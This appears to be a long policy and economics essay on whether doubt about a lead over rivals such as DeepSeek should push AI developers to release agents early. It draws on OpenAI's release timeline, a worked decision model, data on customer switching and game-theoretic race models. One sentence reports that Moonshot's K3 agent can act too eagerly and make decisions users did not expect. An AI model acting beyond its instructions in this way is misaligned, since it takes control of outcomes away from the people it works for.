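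Training R1 from V3 added very little to the cost. A later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* puts the added cost at $294,000, again at $2 per GPU-hour, though nobody outside DeepSeek had that figure in January. The figure does not cover the company's total spending. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion.

For a company trying to keep its customers, the price of using R1 was more alarming than the cost of training it, because customers notice their own bills and don't care what a training run cost. NDTV (2025) reported that DeepSeek advertised R1 as 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than o1, depending on the task, which would lower a customer's bill by at least 95%.

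The dates suggest that attention mattered at least as much as ability or cost. R1 came out in the week of 20 January, and Nvidia's shares fell on the 27th. The model had not improved in between, but DeepSeek's app had quickly reached the top of Apple's download chart, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* connects the fall in share prices to the chatbot's popularity, which seemed to undermine the belief that better AI needs ever more computing power. Amodei suspects that people also liked R1 because it showed its reasoning, which o1 mostly hid.

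Investors were thus asking how many chips the industry would buy, which is only loosely related to how many months DeepSeek was behind. An American developer would have been wrong to treat the fall in Nvidia's shares as news about its own lead. Whatever developers could learn from R1 about the lead had by then been available for a week, and much of it for longer.

### How far behind DeepSeek was

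DeepSeek had almost caught up with released models. It compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024, and released R1 about five weeks after that date. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, R1 scored 9.4%, the highest of any publicly available system at the time, according to the Center for AI Safety.

OpenAI had a better model, however. It had unveiled o3 in December but had not yet released it, so the public compared R1 with o3's predecessor, o1. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of o3, which scored 13% on the same exam in its strongest setting. A few days later OpenAI's deep research product, which let the full o3 browse the web and run code, scored 26.5%. That score can't be fairly compared with R1's, because R1 had to answer without looking anything up.

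DeepSeek's next update allows an estimate of the lead in hindsight. In late May 2025, DeepSeek released R1-0528, which *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1* describes as approaching the performance of o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was about five months after OpenAI unveiled o3 and a little over four months after the first R1. The estimate is rough because DeepSeek had only approached o3, and OpenAI may have improved o3 in the meantime. Still, the lead was probably at least four months when released models suggested a lag of five weeks.

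OpenAI knew what o3 could do, so it had less reason than the public to think its lead had vanished. Altman's reply to R1 fits this. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) reports that he called R1 "an impressive model", particularly for its price, and added that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models". Altman did have the better model, though a chief executive would probably have said this in any case.

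Amodei judged that DeepSeek had produced a model close to American models that were seven to ten months older. His estimate is easy to misapply because he was referring to V3, not R1, and comparing training dates. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. The gap between Sonnet's release in June 2024 and V3's in December was six months. He also thought Sonnet was still notably better than V3, and if so, the true lag was longer than either count.

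Amodei gave no such figure for R1. He wrote that it essentially replicated o1, and that this was possible because the method was new. Companies were still spending so little on reinforcement learning that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and several of them could afford that. He expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly as spending grew, but it had not obviously passed by May, when DeepSeek came close to o3.

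Both estimates of the lag can be correct. DeepSeek was more than half a year behind in general models, which took a great deal of computing power, and weeks or months behind in a new technique that still took little computing power to copy. A leader that planned to withhold an agent would have needed to know which kind of advance the agent depended on.

Later measurements fit Amodei's estimate better than the idea that China had caught up. Epoch AI and CAISI found lags of seven and eight months, but those figures don't measure V3 by itself, so they can't confirm his estimate. They do suggest that anyone who concluded in January 2025 that the American lead was down to weeks had wrongly generalized from one case of fast copying.

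### What OpenAI had already planned

The best evidence that R1 changed OpenAI's plans is a sentence in Altman's reply: "we will pull up some releases." Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) dates the post to late on Monday 27 January, although newspapers in Asia date it to the 28th. Altman didn't name the releases or say how far OpenAI would move them. In the same series of posts, according to NDTV, he wrote that OpenAI was "mostly" excited to continue with its research roadmap. OpenAI also had a reason to look energetic whether or not it changed any dates, because its main supplier had just lost a sixth of its market value.

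Two reports help establish what OpenAI had intended before then. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Nears Launch of AI Agent Tool to Automate Tasks for Users* appeared in November 2024. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*, published just before o3-mini's release, traces OpenAI's announcements about the model back to December.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2024 | OpenAI tells staff that it will release Operator in January | Bloomberg |
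| 20 November | DeepSeek releases a preview of R1 | DeepSeek |
| December | DeepSeek releases V3 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| December | OpenAI unveils o3 and says that the new model could be out by the end of January | BGR |
| 17 January 2025 | Altman says that o3-mini is "~a couple of weeks" away | BGR |
| Week of 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 | NDTV |
| 23 January | OpenAI releases Operator, and Altman promises o3-mini to free users | BGR |
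| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall by 17%, and Altman promises to "pull up some releases" | Wccftech, Axios |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini | Center for AI Safety |
| About 3 February | OpenAI releases deep research | Center for AI Safety |

### The reasoning model

OpenAI had been aiming since December to release o3-mini at the end of January. On 17 January, before DeepSeek-R1 came out, Altman announced that the company had finalised a version and was starting the release process. OpenAI released it two weeks later, on 31 January. These dates don't support the view, often expressed at the time, that o3-mini was OpenAI's answer to DeepSeek. The Center for AI Safety wrote that OpenAI "responded to DeepSeek-R1 by releasing o3-mini", and the technology news site Techzine took the same view.

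R1 therefore brought o3-mini forward by a few days at most, and quite possibly not at all. It could also have prevented a delay, since software often ships late and a company with a suddenly famous competitor has a strong reason to keep to its date. But keeping an already announced launch on schedule is a much smaller effect than the one described in the argument for early deployment.

R1 may have had more influence on what OpenAI charged. On 23 January, after R1 was released, Altman promised that free ChatGPT users would also get o3-mini. DeepSeek had offered a free preview of R1 since November. On 26 January, the day before the market fell, Altman added that ChatGPT Plus subscribers would get 100 o3-mini queries a day. Techzine suggested that o3-mini might not have been free without the Chinese competitor, which is plausible, though nobody has shown what OpenAI would have charged otherwise.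 Companies ordinarily cut prices to defend market share, and doing so doesn't require them to release an agent before it is safe.

OpenAI released o3-mini as a tool, though it was the first model that OpenAI rated "Medium" risk for autonomy.

### The agents

Operator is the most important case for the argument because it was a general agent that could book travel and carry out other tasks in a browser for the user. It came out on 23 January, three days after R1. Taken alone, those dates would make it a clear example of a leading company rushing out an agent because it feared losing its lead.

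But OpenAI's leadership had announced the January launch at a staff meeting on 13 November, according to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources. That was a week before DeepSeek released the preview of R1. R1 could therefore have brought Operator forward by at most eight days, from the last day of January, unless the launch had been about to slip past that month. Neither Bloomberg nor BGR reports that it was.

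The competitors that Bloomberg mentions are all American. Anthropic had already unveiled an agent that could operate a user's computer, Microsoft had launched agents that sent emails and managed records, and Google was reportedly preparing one. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid losing customers to them. Operator would then be a defensive deployment, but a reactive one, because Anthropic's agent was already public. Or OpenAI may have expected agents to sell. Altman had predicted in October that agents would feel like the next giant breakthrough, and Bloomberg noted that OpenAI and its competitors were getting diminishing returns from their costly efforts to build more advanced models.

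Either way, OpenAI in this period doesn't fit the argument's first premise, that a leader sure of its margin would hold back its agents. OpenAI decided to release Operator before R1 gave anyone a reason to doubt the margin, and as far as the record shows, it was not withholding agents until safety work was finished.

Deep research is the release whose timing R1 is most likely to have changed. It came about a week after Altman's promise, and neither Bloomberg nor BGR gives an earlier date for it. Given a question, the system spends five to 30 minutes searching the web and analysing what it finds, then delivers a report. It is an agent because it takes many steps without supervision, but it has much less power to act than Operator, because the person who reads the report decides what to do next.

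A week is too short to build a system like deep research, so OpenAI must have had it at least nearly ready when R1 appeared. If the company was still finishing it, R1 could have advanced the launch by days or perhaps a few weeks. R1 could have advanced it by several months only if OpenAI had already finished deep research and was holding it back. Such a shift would be strong evidence for the argument, and an internal schedule from January 2025 could show whether it happened. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that OpenAI was working on several agent projects and that the browser tool was the closest to completion, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was holding back a finished version of deep research.

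OpenAI also limited access to deep research at launch. It was available only to subscribers paying $200 a month, who could make at most 100 queries a month, and it was not available in the European Union. Techzine attributes the limits to the enormous amount of computing power each query needed. That is enough to explain them, though they would also suit a company that wanted to announce a product before it was ready to serve many customers.

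### Whether the hurry affected safety

A leader that deploys early to protect its position might save time by testing less. R1 came out too late to have shortened the outside testing of OpenAI's o3-mini. On 17 January, the week before R1's release, Altman thanked the external safety researchers who had tested o3-mini and announced that OpenAI had finalised a version. OpenAI might still have trimmed some internal checks in the last two weeks before o3-mini's release.

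Deep research gives more cause for concern because OpenAI released it without a system card. It also gave the public its first access to the full o3, so the Center for AI Safety argued that OpenAI appeared to have broken a voluntary commitment to publish such reports, including safety evaluation results, for all significant new models.

Releasing deep research without a system card fits with a rushed launch, and the launch came a week after Altman had promised to speed up. But the missing card doesn't establish that OpenAI skipped any tests. A company can run its evaluations and publish them late, or decide that a new product built on an announced model doesn't need its own report. Showing that R1 was responsible would require evidence that OpenAI had scheduled a test or a system card for deep research and dropped it after 20 January.

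R1 also weakened one reason for American companies to hold back, since they could no longer keep reasoning at o1's level out of the wrong hands by guarding their own models. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and warned that users could trick it into giving dangerous instructions or retrain it to remove its safeguards. Google can close the account of a hacker who misuses Gemini, as the Center for AI Safety pointed out, but nobody can cut off someone running R1 on a private machine. R1 weakened the case for withholding agents much less, because it couldn't act as one.

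### Slowing the rival instead

Amodei concluded from R1 that the United States should enforce its export controls on advanced chips more strictly, not that Anthropic should release its models sooner. He wrote that DeepSeek had made the controls even more important than they had been a week earlier. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought both countries would have such systems if China could get that many chips. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

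Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and would gain from the controls, and he had been calling for them before R1 appeared. But his proposal shows that a worried leader can also try to lengthen its lead by holding its rival back, an option missing from the argument for early deployment, which considers only deploying or waiting.

But export controls take a long time to work. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The United States had banned their sale to China in October 2023, more than a year before the training run, and Amodei assumes that DeepSeek's H800s were probably shipped before the ban. Tightening controls today may therefore do little to slow the models a rival trains over the next year, and a developer that has to decide this month whether to release an agent can't wait that long.

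## When doubt about the margin makes early deployment the better choice

A developer that has to decide this month must weigh the risk of an accident against the risk that a rival comes first. Doubt about the lead changes the second risk, and a small worked example can show how much doubt is enough to change the decision.

### A worked example

Suppose the leader needs *S* months to make its agent safe, and a rival will deploy a comparable agent in *L* months. The leader knows *S* but not *L*. If it releases the agent now, the expected loss from an accident is *G*. For instance, a 10% chance of an accident that causes a loss of 30 gives *G* = 3. Waiting avoids that expected loss, but the leader loses *F* if the rival deploys first. *F* includes only the loss from being second instead of first, since the leader would face some competition either way.

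Deploying now costs *G*, and waiting costs *F* multiplied by the chance that the rival arrives in time. The leader should therefore wait if:

chance that *L* is less than *S* < *G* ÷ *F*

Let *S* be 6 months, *G* be 3 and *F* be 10, where the costs can be read as hundreds of millions of dollars. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. With these values, the leader should wait if the chance of a rival within six months is below 30%.

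Now suppose the leader's beliefs about *L* follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its standard deviation measures the leader's doubt: the leader thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the true lead is within one standard deviation of its best estimate. Deploying now costs 3 in every row of this table:

| Best estimate of the lead | Standard deviation | Chance of a rival within 6 months | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
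|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2 months | 16% | 1.6 | Wait |
| 8 months | 5 months | 34% | 3.4 | Deploy |
| 4 months | 2 months | 84% | 8.4 | Deploy |
| 4 months | 5 months | 66% | 6.6 | Deploy |

If the leader's best estimate of its lead is eight months, with a standard deviation of two months, it should wait. If the standard deviation grows to five months, the leader should deploy early, even though the best estimate and the rival's speed haven't changed. Early deployment becomes the better choice when the standard deviation reaches about 3.8 months.

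The argument for early deployment can be right, but only if the loss from coming second, multiplied by its probability, is greater than the loss from deploying early. In the top row of the table, all the argument's premises hold. The leader doesn't know the size of its lead, gets no warning, and would lose 10 by coming second but only 3 by deploying early. Waiting is still the better choice, because a 16% chance of losing 10 is an average loss of 1.6.

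When the best estimate of the lead is about four months, more doubt makes waiting more attractive. The leader expects the rival to arrive before the safety work is done, and a wider spread makes that expectation more likely to be wrong. The effect is too small to change the decision in the table. But if *F* were only 4, the leader would wait whenever the chance of a rival was below 75%, so it would deploy if the standard deviation were two months and wait if it were five.

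More doubt always moves the chance of a rival closer to 50%, whether it started above or below. A leader whose best estimate is longer than *S* will therefore never put the chance above 50%, however unsure it is, so doubt can lead it to deploy only if *F* is more than twice *G*. If *F* were 6 instead of 10, no amount of doubt around an eight-month estimate would justify an early release. Most published estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones, so a real leader that needs six months could have a best estimate longer or shorter than *S*.

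The example also assumes that the leader bears all the harm from its own accidents. If half the harm fell on other people and the leader ignored that half, its *G* would be 1.5 and it would wait only if the chance of a rival was below 15%. It would then deploy even in the top row of the table, where it is fairly confident of its lead. A regulator might blame this release on uncertainty about China, even though making the company liable for the damage would have been enough to prevent it.

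A standard deviation of five months also implies a 5% chance that *L* is negative, meaning that the rival already has a comparable agent and has kept it secret. This possibility isn't a good reason to hurry, because such a rival could respond to a launch at once. If deploying today didn't reduce the loss in those cases, its expected loss would rise from 3 to about 3.5, and it would no longer be clearly better than waiting.

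### Reviewing the decision every month

In practice, the leader can review its decision every month instead of choosing once between releasing now and waiting the full six months. Suppose each month of safety work reduces the expected harm from accidents by 0.5. Another month of work is worth doing if the chance that the rival appears during that month is below 5% (0.5 ÷ 10).

For a leader with an eight-month estimate and a standard deviation of two months, that chance stays below 5% for five months and rises to almost 10% in the sixth. The leader should do five months of safety work and release the agent a month early. With a standard deviation of five months, the chance passes 5% in the fourth month, so the leader should do three months of work. The extra doubt shortens the wait from five months to three, whereas in the all-or-nothing version it cut the wait from six months to none.

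This depends on safety work steadily reducing the danger. If an agent with half its testing done is nearly as dangerous as one with none, the leader gains little from three months of work, and the all-or-nothing version is more accurate. Developers may not know which pattern their own safety work follows.

### An agent held in reserve

The leader in these examples does nothing when the rival appears, but a real one could keep a working agent on its servers and launch it as soon as needed. Suppose a quick launch would halve the loss from coming second, to 5. In the case that favoured deployment, where the chance of a rival was 34%, the expected loss from waiting would fall from 3.4 to 1.7. The loss from deploying would still be 3, so waiting is again the better choice.

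Waiting is better as long as a quick launch in response would prevent at least about 13% of the loss. A fairer calculation would also count the accident risk, because safety work on an agent launched in a hurry may be unfinished. Even if every response brought the full accident loss of 3, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.3446 × 8, or about 2.8, which is still slightly less than from deploying now.

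The claim that the leader gets no warning in time is therefore the weakest part of the argument when the leader has a reserve, because the rival's launch can itself be the warning. A developer that already sells a tool built on the same model has customers, billing and servers in place, and may only need to switch on connections it had kept off. But even with a reserve, a leader that expects its rival in about four months should deploy now, because half of a very likely loss is still more than 3.

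Some American companies may already work this way. A few days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on Artificial Analysis's index. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports speculation that American laboratories keep trained models in reserve for such occasions, but notes that no public evidence confirms it. Training a leading model takes more than a few days, so Anthropic must have had Opus 5 at least nearly ready, though it may have been due out that week anyway.

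Keeping a reserve costs money because the leader has to keep building and updating an agent that earns nothing, and it needs spare computing power for launch day. Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions within days of releasing K3 because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted it. A leader that had promised its spare chips to other projects might likewise have an excellent agent but be unable to offer it to many customers.

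The same shortage can protect the leader, because a rival that runs out of servers can't take all the leader's customers at once. After *L* months, the loss may build over a quarter or two, which gives the reserve time to take effect.

### What it would be worth to know the lead

If the leader could learn *L* exactly, it would deploy now if the rival was going to arrive within six months and wait otherwise. With a 34% chance of the rival arriving that soon, the leader's expected loss would be 0.3446 × 3, or about 1.03. Without this knowledge, its best choice was to deploy at a loss of 3, so the knowledge is worth almost 2, or two-thirds of the loss from an early release. A leader should therefore be willing to devote substantial resources to learning *L*.

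Imperfect knowledge provides most of this benefit. An inspection that cut the standard deviation from five months to two would reduce the expected loss to about 1.6. A reserve agent partly substitutes for knowledge. The leader with a reserve already has an expected loss of only 1.7, so learning *L* exactly would reduce it by just 0.7.

The informed leader still deploys early in the 34% of cases where the rival really is close. Knowing the rival's position prevents only the unnecessary early releases. It can even make early deployment more likely if the leader was already fairly confident about the size of its lead. With a standard deviation of two months, the uninformed leader always waits, while an informed one deploys early in the 16% of cases where the rival is about to arrive. This reduces the leader's expected loss from 1.6 to 0.5, but the public may not benefit, because it now faces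 an accident risk that it would have avoided if the leader had waited.

Better information about rivals will make a nervous leader more patient on average but may make a confident one less patient, so whether it reduces early releases depends on what leaders currently believe.

### What a late agent loses

All of this depends on *F*, and the best evidence for its size is how readily customers change suppliers. The first company to sell a good agent may win customers who never leave. It may also learn from how they use the agent, or become so embedded in their computer systems that they can't replace it with a better one. If customers switch easily, a leader that enters the market second can win them back, and *F* is small.

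Integration is the most plausible reason agents would be harder to replace than chatbots. A programmer can ask another chatbot the same question in a minute, but a company that uses a coding agent has given it permissions and passwords, connected it to the programs that test and publish the company's software, and perhaps written checks to suit the way the agent behaves. Taboga counts all of these as switching costs. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets different models connect to the same tools and data, makes some of this work reusable. Yet *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that login systems and the choice of model can still be specific to one supplier, and that an agent's stored memory is hard to move. Leaving a supplier can therefore become harder even as prices fall.

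Usage data show a less settled market. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, analysed data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. The ten most popular models there in December 2025 had about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place at some point in the year. Programmers had widely preferred Anthropic's models until late August, when xAI released a fast, cheap coding model and took much of the market. xAI was late to coding, which suggests that a good product can make up for a late start.

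By July 2026, the four largest American laboratories had lost much more of their share. Taboga estimates that their closed models' share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from 62% in January to 23% six months later. Lindy, an American start-up, reportedly moved everything from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Even so, the laboratories' traffic nearly tripled over those six months because the market grew almost eightfold. They mostly missed out on new business, which is less serious than losing existing customers.

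OpenRouter probably makes switching look easier than it is, because it is designed to let developers change models without rewriting their software. Its customers are disproportionately young technology companies, and almost half of recent usage was programming. A hospital with an agent inside its records system would find it much harder to switch.

Larger firms do seem to stick with what they have. Demirer and colleagues also had data on companies that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In any given month, slightly more than half of them used a single model, and most of the others put over 90% of their usage on one. These figures show that firms settle on one model, but they are little evidence of whether firms would leave OpenAI for a competitor, because nearly all the widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI.

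When Anthropic replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of the new model on OpenRouter grew almost exactly as fast as usage of the old one fell, with little effect on other companies' models. This is better evidence of loyalty to a supplier. In *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier analysis of the same marketplace, Fradkin (2025) noted that Claude 3.7 stayed ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in usage, although Gemini cost less than half as much per word of input and scored 72.9% on a coding test, compared with Claude's 60.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Google was still limiting access to Gemini, but customers seem to want something that these tests don't measure, perhaps reliability, familiarity or a good fit with their coding software.

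*How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, finds that AI companies' prices are consistent with putting adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit. This would make sense if the companies expected early customers to stay, though they might also do it to impress investors.

Together, the usage data suggest that a company that comes second with an agent suffers losses but can usually recover, at least among customers who write software. That would put *F* well below the near-total loss in Tan's model of pre-emption. Whether *F* is also less than twice the accident cost will depend on the product. Below that threshold, doubt stops mattering to a leader with a long enough lead. For a travel-booking agent with few safeguards to finish and many impatient customers, *F* could easily be above the threshold.

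### Usage data, trust and attacks

The first company to deploy an agent also learns from it. Customers' corrections and complaints show where the agent goes wrong, and a competitor can't buy them. It might try distillation instead, but Taboga explains why copying an agent's outputs works less well for long tasks. If the copy has a small chance ε of departing from the original's behaviour at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in *T* steps is:

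1 − (1 − ε)^T

With ε at 1%, the copy has about a 5% chance of straying over five steps and a 63% chance over a hundred. Once it has strayed, it is in a situation the original never showed it how to handle. An agent trained by trial and error has made such mistakes and learned to recover from them. Experience with agents may therefore be a more lasting advantage than experience with chatbots, although Taboga considers the question open. A leader that waits can still gather some of this experience by letting its own staff use the agent, but their requests will differ from those of a million customers.

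Some customers care more about trust than about which supplier was first. Banks, hospitals and government departments need a supplier that documents how it handles data and accepts legal responsibility when something goes wrong. Moonshot has acknowledged that K3 can be too eager when instructions are ambiguous and make decisions the user didn't expect. For such buyers, a later agent with a good safety record may be worth more than an earlier one without it. Waiting then reduces *F* as well as *G*, because the safety work is part of what they pay for.

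Investors' reaction to K3 gives a crude estimate of how much a new rival harms existing AI developers. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, shares in two Chinese developers, Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17%. Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet listed their shares, but contracts that track their expected share prices fell by 1.8% and 5.0%. Taboga suggests that the American companies lost less because they sell a whole service, including applications, servers and contracts, and not just a model. However, the contracts tracking Anthropic and OpenAI trade thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges, and a renewed war between the United States and Iran was unsettling markets that week. K3 also matched the American models without clearly beating them. Still, if a near-equal rival were ruinous for the leaders, investors would probably have marked them down further.

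A reserve agent recovers much less of the loss when the harm comes from an attack. If criminals or a hostile state get a capable hacking agent before defenders do, no quick response will bring back stolen medical records. The time available may also be short, since AISI put leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. For a company that protects power stations, *F* could easily be many times *G*, and in the example it would then be better to give the company an unfinished agent under supervision. Selling the agent to everyone would only raise *G*, because some of the buyers would be attackers.

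### When both sides hide their progress

In the worked example, the rival's arrival date does not depend on what the leader does. But a real rival is making the same calculation about the leader. Economists study such situations as *pre-emption games*, in which each player chooses when to move and the first to move gains more than the second.

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms that choose when to adopt a new technology. Suppose the best time to launch is month 12, when going first is worth 10 and going second is worth 4. Each firm would then rather launch in month 11 than be second in month 12. But its competitor can foresee this and will prefer to launch in month 10, and so on, until one of them launches so early that going first is worth only 4. The fear of coming second thus eliminates the advantage of going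 first, even though neither firm is uncertain about the other.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms can wait until the later date that suits them best, and neither has a reason to move sooner. The evidence on switching is relevant here because the easier it is for a late agent to win customers back, the more likely it is that two developers can both wait without an agreement.

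If the argument for early deployment is right, secrecy should make firms hastier. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms each work on an innovation that improves by random amounts at random times, and each firm sees only its own progress. A firm pays a running cost to continue and can stop at any time to patent what it has. The other firm then gets a smaller payoff. A firm that waits may get a better invention or may lose the patent to its rival.

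The best strategy is to patent once the innovation's value passes a threshold that falls over time. A firm knows only that its competitor hasn't patented yet. As time passes, the competitor has had longer to improve its invention, so it is more likely to be one lucky result away from filing. Each firm therefore becomes more afraid that the other will file first, and more willing to settle for a modest invention.

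If both firms can see each other's progress, a firm that sees its competitor close to the threshold will file slightly earlier for fear that the competitor will file first. The competitor knows this and will file earlier still, so the threshold drops immediately to a level that it would only approach after a very long time under secrecy. Under the model's conditions, firms therefore wait longer on average when their progress is secret. They still stop sooner than two firms that shared their profits would, at least when each firm's payoff depends only on its own invention.

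This is a real problem for the claim that hidden progress drives early deployment, but the model differs from the AI case in important ways. Its two firms are equally good and start level, so neither is a leader that already has a finished agent. It also leaves out the harm an early agent can do to people, since patenting early only makes the patent less valuable. Finally, it compares secrecy for both firms with openness for both, whereas in the worked example only the leader learned something and the rival's behaviour didn't change. A leader that privately learns its rival is far behind can relax, while public information showing that the two are nearly level might make both hurry.

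The rival's existence can be secret as well. In *Potential competition in preemption games*, Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012) let two competitors enter at random, secret times, so a firm discovers its competitor only when the competitor moves and ends the game. A leader who fears a hidden programme is in a similar position. Here, too, secrecy tends to reduce the waste from rushing. The pressure to move builds steadily in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, but here it rises in some periods and falls in others, so a long silence from the other side isn't always a reason for more alarm.

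A visible lead can discourage a rival. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that, under some conditions, even a tiny head start is enough to make competitors give up, provided they can't leap ahead. Such a leader would want everyone to know the size of its lead, and could then take its time over safety. But first place on OpenRouter changed hands repeatedly within a year, and a laboratory that has seen leaders overtaken so often has little reason to quit.

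A developer uses up its lead while it tests its agent for safety. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* models two players who can each pay to find out whether a risky move is a good idea before making it. Whoever moves first has an advantage, and neither player can see how much the other has investigated. More investigation by one player can lead the other to investigate more or less, depending on what they believed at the start. A leader therefore can't assume that its own careful testing will encourage its rival to be careful.

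The effect of secrecy also depends on what is hidden. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, firms hide their progress, which makes them slower to act. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a technology whose development can cause a disaster that ruins both firms. Each firm has trouble seeing whether the other has stopped, and long delays in finding out can keep both developing it.

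## What formal models say about racing an unseen rival

Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent race model leaves out the harm an early release can do to other people. Three other models of technology races include a disaster that hits every competitor at once, and in all three, competitors may not know something about each other. Whether that makes the race more dangerous depends on what they don't know.

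None of the models distinguishes agents from tools. Each has a single technology that becomes more valuable and more dangerous as it advances, so anyone who applies them to the release of agents has to add assumptions.

### Two states that trade safety for speed

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that compete to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. Each state has a capability *x*, which stands for its money, talent and other resources. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is:

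*k* = *x* − *s*

The state that performs better is more likely to win. The winner then uses the technology. It works with probability *s*, the safety level the winner chose, and otherwise causes a disaster. At a safety level of 0.7, the winner runs a 30% risk of disaster.

*Enmity*, written η, measures how much a state minds losing to its rival. A state values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe win at 1 − η. With enmity at 0.9, the rival's safe win is worth 0.1, barely better than a disaster.

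*Decisiveness*, written *m*, measures how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning:

chance that state 1 wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

A state that is ahead by 0.1 in performance wins 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 65% of the time if it is 6. If decisiveness is infinite, the state with the better performance always wins. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this extreme case in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) and found that competitors who know more about each other can end up in more danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the race and asked whether the finding still held.

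They compare three levels of knowledge. With *no information*, neither state knows even its own capability. With *private information*, each knows its own capability but not its rival's. With *public information*, each knows both capabilities. In every case, both states know that each capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ.

An AI developer that can test its own models but can't see its rival's is in roughly the private case. To apply the model to agents, suppose winning means being the first to field a general agent, and *s* is the share of the safety work a developer finishes before release. Full safety then means holding the agent back until the work is done. If that takes six months, one unit of performance corresponds to six months. Rivals are then two months apart on average, and never more than six, if capabilities range from 0 to 1. If the range is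 0 to 3, they are six months apart on average and at most 18. This translation leaves out the income a developer could earn from tools while it waits.

### When the better performer always wins

The fully decisive race is simple enough to solve by hand. Start with public information and call the gap between the two capabilities Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without tempting the laggard to overtake. To overtake, the laggard would have to choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's, and its win would be worth about that much. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)*s*. The leader can raise its safety until the two are equal:

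*s* − Δ = (1 − η)*s*, so *s* = Δ ÷ η

With enmity at 0.9 and a gap of 0.27, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. At the same enmity, a gap of 0.9 lets it be fully safe. If a gap of 1 represents six months, the leader needs everyone to know that it is at least 5.4 months ahead to be fully safe. With a known lead of four months, it would run a 26% risk of disaster.

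With private information, a state has to choose from its own capability alone. If it cuts its safety slightly, it beats some rivals that would otherwise have beaten it, and each of those wins is worth η*s* more than losing. But it also takes more risk in all the races it would have won anyway. These effects balance when:

*s* = *x* ÷ (1 + η)

A state with a capability of 0.5 that does not know its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.26. If capabilities were public, it would choose 0.06 against a rival at 0.45 and 0.5 against a rival at 0.05. Not knowing the rival's capability therefore makes the state more careful when the rival is close and less careful when the rival is far behind. Whether this is dangerous on average depends on how often the two states are close.

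With no information, both states choose the same safety level, μ ÷ 2η, or full safety if that value exceeds 1. They are cautious because neither knows whether it is strong or weak, so neither can tell whether reducing safety would change the result.

The expected risk of disaster is then an average over all possible capabilities. For public information it is η/μ − η²/3μ², as long as μ is at least η. For private information it is 1 − 2μ/3(1 + η) if μ is at most 1 + η, and (1 + η)²/3μ² if μ is larger. With enmity at 0.9, these formulas give:

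| Knowledge | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0 |
| Own capability only | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Both capabilities | 0.63 | 0.27 |

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the 2016 model. Its formula for public information looks different but gives the same values, 0.63 and 0.27.

Hiding the rival's capability makes the race slightly more dangerous if the states are sure to be close, but halves the risk if they may be far apart. In the wider range, a state with a capability above 1.9 chooses full safety when it can't see its rival, so a disaster is possible only if both states are below 1.9, which happens in 40% of races. When capabilities are public, a disaster is possible whenever the gap is under 0.9, which happens in 51% of races. A state at the very top of the range takes no risk when it can't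 see its rival, but would run an average risk of 15% if it could, because the rival would sometimes be just behind.

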